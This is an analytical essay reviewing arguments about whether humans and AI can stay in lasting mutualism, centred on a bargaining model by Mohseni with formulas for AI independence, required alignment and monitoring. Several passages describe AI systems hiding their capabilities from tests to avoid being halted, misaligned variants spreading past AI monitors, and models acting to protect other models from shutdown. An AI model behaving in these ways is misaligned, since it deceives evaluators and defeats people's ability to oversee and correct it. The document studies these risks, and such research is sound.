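In an essay published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that when AI enables people to do new things, they remain indispensable and keep their bargaining power at work and in politics. They become easier to replace when AI copies what they already do. This is a reason to build the first kind of AI, but it doesn't show that companies will.

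### Control, law and attachment

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to test two further versions of the hope. The computer scientist Yann LeCun thinks AI will remain subservient, however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. The economist Robin Hanson would rely on a law that all parties accept. People could then live on income from what they own, even if nobody needed their work.

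Mohseni also discusses the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who would give AI systems the right to make contracts and own property. An AI that can keep its earnings has a reason to go on trading. If trade with people brings it 10 units a year, while seizing their property would bring 50 units once and end the trade, it does better to keep trading if it expects the trade to last more than five years. If trade brings only 1 unit a year, it has to expect more than 50 years of trade. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems from their argument because these "may simply not need anything from humans".

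A more ambitious idea is to join humans and AI so closely that they become something like a single organism. To do this, engineers might require several systems, each supervised by different people, to approve any large payment, or build AI that works much better with decades of private data from the people it serves. Supporters argue that keeping AI as an obedient tool will fail because companies that give it more freedom will outcompete those that don't. But this competition also threatens the partnership, because it would favour a company whose AI did not have to wait for human approval.

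Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, hopes that AI will protect people out of self-interest. An AI can be in many places at once, so Hendrycks treats its identity as a pattern of information that different beings carry to different degrees. The AI tries to maximise

sum over all beings of (connectedness × wellbeing)

where connectedness is the share of its pattern that a being carries. In the simplest version, all who hold a piece of information divide the credit for it equally. Common knowledge then counts for almost nothing, while a private memory counts for a lot. An AI that had worked with one person for years would lose part of itself if that person came to harm. Hendrycks therefore considers personalisation and privacy safety measures, and thinks a general model that serves hundreds of millions of people is dangerous because it has no close ties to any of them.

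The formula protects people less than this suggests. Suppose an AI's pattern has 100 equally informative pieces, five of which are memories it shares with one person. The person's connectedness is 2.5 per cent and the AI's is 97.5 per cent. If the person dies and the AI keeps the memories, the AI's connectedness rises to 100 per cent. As long as the AI's wellbeing does not change, the formula counts the death as a loss only if the person's wellbeing was higher than the AI's. A person who carries part of the pattern that the AI has not stored is better protected. Hendrycks calls the formulas a starting point, and another version might avoid the problem.

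Hendrycks adds that AI systems attached to different people would defend humanity together. He also argues that an AI that discarded a weak partner would lose the trust of other AI systems, because they too will be outdated one day. He admits that concern for reputation seldom deters completely. Other systems might also regard humans as a special case, much as farmers who replaced their horses with tractors kept their neighbours' trust. Hendrycks cites experiments in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown as evidence that AI is already developing wider attachments, but attachment to other models offers humans little reassurance.

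Stuart Russell and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton think the outcome depends on what AI cares about. Hinton argues that an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Russell wants machines to be uncertain about what people want, so that they defer to people. Mohseni agrees that care is essential and tries to work out how much people would need.

### What a bargain guarantees

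Mohseni distinguishes the baseline, which is people's situation before AI, from the disagreement point, which is their situation if they and the AI now failed to agree. A bargain guarantees only that each side does at least as well as at its disagreement point, so it can leave people worse off than the baseline. Similarly, a farmer who can sell only to one supermarket will accept any price that is better than letting the crop rot, even if other shops paid more before the supermarket drove them out.

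In the model, people and AI divide one unit of resources, of which people receive a share x. The other quantities are:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| x_h | The share that leaves people as well off as before AI |
| κ | Capability: how much the AI achieves towards its own goal per unit of resources |
| θ | Independence: the fraction of its productivity that the AI keeps without people |
| α | Alignment: the weight of human welfare in the AI's payoff, from 0 to 1 |
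| δ | The fraction of their former welfare that people lose if bargaining fails |

Human welfare is 1 − e^(−s·x), where x is the share of resources people hold and s is how productive those resources are in their hands. Before AI, people have all the resources and s is 1, so their welfare is about 0.63. If AI makes resources five times as productive, a share of 0.2 gives people the same welfare, because 5 × 0.2 = 1, so x_h is 0.2.

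An AI that does not care about people gives them resources only because they make it more productive. If it keeps everything and works without them, it achieves κ × θ. If it gives them enough to sustain their work, it achieves κ × (1 − x). It gains from the partnership only if x is less than 1 − θ, while people gain only if x is more than x_h. Both can gain only if

θ < 1 − x_h

which means that θ must be below 0.8 here. (If sustaining human work and institutions takes a larger share than x_h, that share replaces x_h in the formula.)

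Suppose the AI's capability is 100 and its independence is 0.6. It achieves 60 alone and could achieve 100 × (1 − x) with people if it gives them a share x of the resources, so it can offer them up to 0.4. If its independence is 0.9, it achieves 90 alone and can offer at most 0.1, half of the 0.2 they need. If its capability were 10 instead of 100, each output would be a tenth as large, but the shares would stay the same. In the model, a partnership based on exchange can end because the AI needs people less, but not simply because it becomes more capable.

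This also limits what comparative advantage can do. If people add 5 per cent to what the AI can achieve, their work has some value, but less than the 20 per cent of resources they need. Competition between AI systems for human partners could raise the human share to at most 1 − θ.

Even when both sides could gain, people may get a poor deal. Mohseni uses an extension of a solution by the mathematician John Nash. It chooses the share that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points, with each gain weighted by that side's bargaining power. Bargaining power here represents advantages such as patience and speed. If θ is 0.6 and people would lose half their former welfare without an agreement, the result is:

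| AI's share of the bargaining power | Resources people receive | Human welfare compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.21 | 103% |
| 80% | 0.13 | 77% |
| Approaching 100% | 0.08 | 50% |

None of these agreements leaves people worse off than they would be without one, but only the first leaves them better off than before AI. In one scenario that Mohseni traces, the AI's independence, its bargaining power and people's losses from disagreement all increase together. Exchange stops keeping people above their baseline when θ is about 0.34, although the limit in that scenario is 0.67.

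People may also have leverage because they can damage the AI's work. If they could destroy output worth 5, they would destroy half of what an AI with a capability of 10 can achieve, but only 5% of what an AI with a capability of 100 can. If the more capable AI were fully independent, it would give up no more than 5% of the resources to avoid the damage. A relationship held together by threats is also not mutualism, because the AI would prefer a world without people.

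### How much the AI would have to care

Once an AI can do everything without people, whatever it leaves them is a loss to its own goal. It will keep them as well off as before only if it values their welfare for its own sake. When the AI has all the bargaining power, the alignment required is

α* = κ / (κ + m)

where m is the extra welfare people would get per unit of additional resources when their share is x_h. In the example, m is 5 × e^(−1), or about 1.84. The required alignment is therefore 10/11.84, or about 0.84, at a capability of 10, and 100/101.84, or about 0.98, at a capability of 100. Giving the AI less bargaining power helps only a little, because under any method of bargaining the required alignment is at least 0.76 in the first case and 0.97 in the second.

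These values depend on the units in which the model compares the AI's goal with human welfare, so nobody could test a real system for an alignment of 0.84. With any fixed units, however, the required alignment approaches 1 if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI relative to their value to people. It stops rising if the resources people hold become more productive as fast as the AI becomes more capable. With a capability of 100 and resources 50 times as productive as before AI, people need only 2 per cent of them, and the required alignment is 0.84 again.

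Training may also make the AI care about the wrong thing. An AI trained on people's approval may value signs of approval more than their welfare. If what it values reflects human welfare only half as strongly as it should, an alignment of 0.9 has the same effect in the model as an alignment of about 0.82.

### Variants that keep more for themselves

Developers copy, modify and retire AI systems, so an aligned system may not remain the most common one. An aligned variant leaves people some resources that a misaligned variant would keep. If variants spread in proportion to what they keep, the misaligned ones will take over unless somebody penalises them. Mohseni calls any such loss a sanction, whether a monitor imposes it, a developer retires the system or its customers leave. Misaligned variants spread if

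loss when detected × probability of detection < share that aligned variants leave to people

Suppose aligned variants leave 20 per cent of their resources to people, and a misaligned variant loses half its resources when monitors detect it. Monitors must then detect at least 40 per cent of misaligned variants to stop them from spreading. If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, they become less reliable as misalignment spreads. Monitors that would detect 90 per cent of misaligned variants if all the monitors were aligned can contain misalignment only while it affects less than 56 per cent of the population. If they would detect only 50 per cent, the tipping point falls to 20 per cent.

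The assumption about how variants spread is open to doubt, because companies currently decide which models to copy, which is closer to breeding than to natural selection. Customers may also prefer considerate systems, which would help aligned models spread. But developers and customers can reward only the behaviour they see, and in the experiments, training on human approval made models more convincing without making them more accurate. A variant that seems considerate while keeping more for itself could therefore still spread.

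AI systems might also have reason to hide their capabilities. In the model, if people would halt any highly capable AI, and hiding takes little effort and usually succeeds, then both aligned and misaligned systems hide what they can do. Tests would then fail to identify the systems that people wanted to halt, and a system caught hiding its capabilities would not necessarily be misaligned.

One well-aligned AI would not make up for the others. When several systems care about people, each would prefer that another support them. Systems that give less grow faster, until those that give more no longer control enough resources to keep people above their baseline.

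### Goals, leverage and who is bargaining

Mohseni's claim that the required alignment approaches 1 assumes that AI goals are insatiable, meaning that extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI as it grows more capable. This is somewhat plausible, because almost any open-ended goal is easier to achieve with more resources. But an AI that wanted only to run a hospital well might gain little from a second power station. Mohseni solved the model for thousands of combinations of parameter values. Where the AI was highly independent, had most of the bargaining power and could leave people much worse off by refusing a deal, the median alignment required was 0.98 if extra resources became more valuable to the AI as it grew more capable, and 0.51 if they did not. These figures are not forecasts, because they depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, but they show how much the assumption affects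 the conclusion.

Matthew Barnett, whose 2024 essay Mohseni answers, argues that an AI that no longer needs people also has less reason to harm them. If people want only food, housing and other goods, a very productive AI could provide these using few of its resources. Mohseni agrees, provided that the AI's goal is limited. If it can get what it wants without taking anything from people, they are no worse off when bargaining fails, even though the partnership has ended. However, an AI could make people worse off without attacking them, by outbidding them for land and energy.

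People may also want to be able to correct the AI. In an extension of the model, the alignment needed for this, when the AI has all the bargaining power, is

r × g / (r × g + c)

where r is the probability that people use their control to correct the AI, g is how fully the AI would otherwise achieve its goal and c is the weight people put on control. If g is 1 and c is 0.3, raising r from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the required alignment from 0.67 to 0.75. The better human oversight works, the more the AI has to care in order to accept it. The result assumes that no amount of goods could compensate people for losing all control. Some people might accept that trade, and for them Barnett's objection stands.

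Mohseni also assumes, without deriving it from the model, that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. But new tasks for people might keep appearing, as they have after earlier waves of automation. To become fully independent, AI would have to do all the work people do, with robots making chips, building power stations and repairing both, so software that writes better software would not be enough. Even partial independence, though, can put people below their baseline if they have little bargaining power.

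The model mostly treats humanity as one party, which may overstate people's bargaining position. If several identical groups can each supply what the AI needs, they undercut one another until the supplier gets no more than it would without a deal. People keep their leverage only if they act together or control something that nobody else can provide. In one example, a group making up 5 per cent of the population controls the computing supply and stays above its baseline without any alignment until the AI is 92 per cent independent. The rest of the population needs an alignment of 0.81 to do the same when the AI is only half independent, because Mohseni assumes they have less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict. Average human welfare could then rise while most people became worse off.

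### Mitochondria, aphids and draught horses

People who expect a lasting partnership often point to mitochondria, which provide cells with energy. Mitochondria descend from free-living bacteria and have been part of other cells for more than a billion years. Hendrycks prefers the example of coral, which shelters algae that supply it with energy. These cases show that very different partners can stay together as long as each still does something the other needs.

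The terms of a symbiosis can become very unequal, though. Most mitochondrial genes have moved to the nucleus of the host cell, which now controls the mitochondria. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion altogether after acquiring a chemical pathway that made it unnecessary. Lasting mutualism often depends on a partner's ability to withhold something. Legumes, for example, can cut back their support for root bacteria that fail to provide nitrogen.

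Park and colleagues base their model of deskilling on *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids. Its genome shrank from about 4,300 genes to 580 as its host took over some of its functions. People correspond to the bacterium in this analogy. The model predicts that they lose skill suddenly as AI approaches expert ability. On a scale from 0 to 1, people's skill is 0.59 when AI reaches 85 per cent of expert ability, 0.16 at 90 per cent, and less than 0.05 at 95 per cent. Relearning is then very slow, because people in the model need some skill to acquire more.

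The evidence for this collapse is weak. Park and colleagues also fitted the model to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, but average scores fell by less than 6 per cent over two decades, and many things besides technology could have caused the decline. Still, the analogy illustrates a danger that mutual dependence can hide. People who can no longer farm, treat patients or run a power grid without AI have more to lose if bargaining fails, so they will accept worse terms.

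Draught horses are the standard counterexample to lasting mutualism. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People keep many of today's horses because they enjoy having them, so affection has preserved some horses that usefulness would not have. People start with advantages that horses never had, including property, laws and control over AI development, but these matter only if people can keep them. Domesticated animals also show that a species can survive in large numbers while another species decides where it lives and whether it breeds.

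### Institutions that needed people

People could also lose influence without any AI deciding to take it. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue, in Mohseni's summary, that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought. A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated. A company that needs skilled staff has to treat them well enough to keep them. If AI does the work, these reasons weaken, even if elections and company boards continue as before.

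Research on oil states by Michael Ross, which Mohseni cites, found that states which depend little on taxing their citizens tend to be less accountable to them. But Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its taxpayers less. Norway still relies on its people for almost everything else, though, so it is only a partial test of what full automation would do.

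Governments already support many people who do no paid work, including children, pensioners and people with severe disabilities, so institutions do not serve people only because they need them. However, these groups have votes, relatives or both, and the state still depends on many of those relatives. Kulveit and colleagues claim only that need is part of the reason, and the effect of automation depends on how large a part. If it is the main reason, automation would remove most of what makes institutions serve people, but much less would change if they act mainly from law, habit and compassion.

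Smith is more optimistic and thinks societies would not let a few owners of AI take everything while most people starved. But he also mentions the Colorado River, where farming uses most of the water and households sometimes run short, and a famine in India in the late 1800s that cash crops are thought to have worsened. In both cases, markets moved necessities to distant buyers with more money. Governments can prevent this, but have not always done so when the people affected had little power.

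Ownership is another possible safeguard. Hanson suggests that if everyone owned shares in AI companies, people could live well without being useful to anyone. But somebody would still have to enforce their property rights. If a few people control the AI that enforces them, everyone else depends on how much those few care about them. If the AI enforces the law by itself, everyone's safety again depends on its alignment. Courts and police can protect the weak from the strong today, but they rely on force and public support that the strong cannot easily replace.

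### Symbiosis as a design goal

A tool that makes a nurse or an engineer better at the job is worth building even if AI will one day do the job alone. Symbiosis can therefore be a good design goal even if the forecast that humans and AI will stay mutually useful is wrong. AI that extends what people can do, which Brynjolfsson prefers, also has a political benefit because it keeps people harder to replace for longer. It would be a mistake to treat this as permanent protection and put less effort into alignment.

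Mohseni recommends measuring how much AI still depends on people for labour, chips and power, as well as how capable it is. A company could report, for instance, how long its data centres would keep running if all human staff stopped work. If that time rose from a day to a year, people would have lost leverage, even if the models had not improved.

Designers could also deliberately make AI depend on people, by requiring human approval or restricting who can make its chips. These restrictions reduce output, which gives competitors a reason to remove them. They also help only the people who control what the AI needs. They would have to bind all major developers, and the public would need a say in how the people in control used their power.

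A party that is growing stronger cannot easily promise to keep today's terms. If people can stop the development of a more capable AI now but not later, they may stop it because they do not trust the later bargain, even when both sides could have gained from continuing. In Mohseni's numerical example, people stopped development needlessly in 65 per cent of the cases when the AI did not care about them and in 86 per cent when its alignment was 0.8. Partial alignment had given them a better first agreement, so they had more to lose. The needless stops disappeared once the AI's alignment was above about 0.995. A binding commitment could also prevent needless stops, but people would have to secure it while they could still stop development, and it would have to hold against an AI that might later outwit whoever enforced it.

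Designers have more direct control over how well people could manage without the AI. A hospital can keep its staff in practice, and a power company can keep equipment that people know how to run by hand. Gan and Gan's model of automated checking suggests that the burden of such practice may be fairly small when the machine is very good. Keeping these abilities would leave people better off if the partnership ended, so they would have less reason to accept a bad bargain, though it would not make them useful to an AI that can do everything itself.
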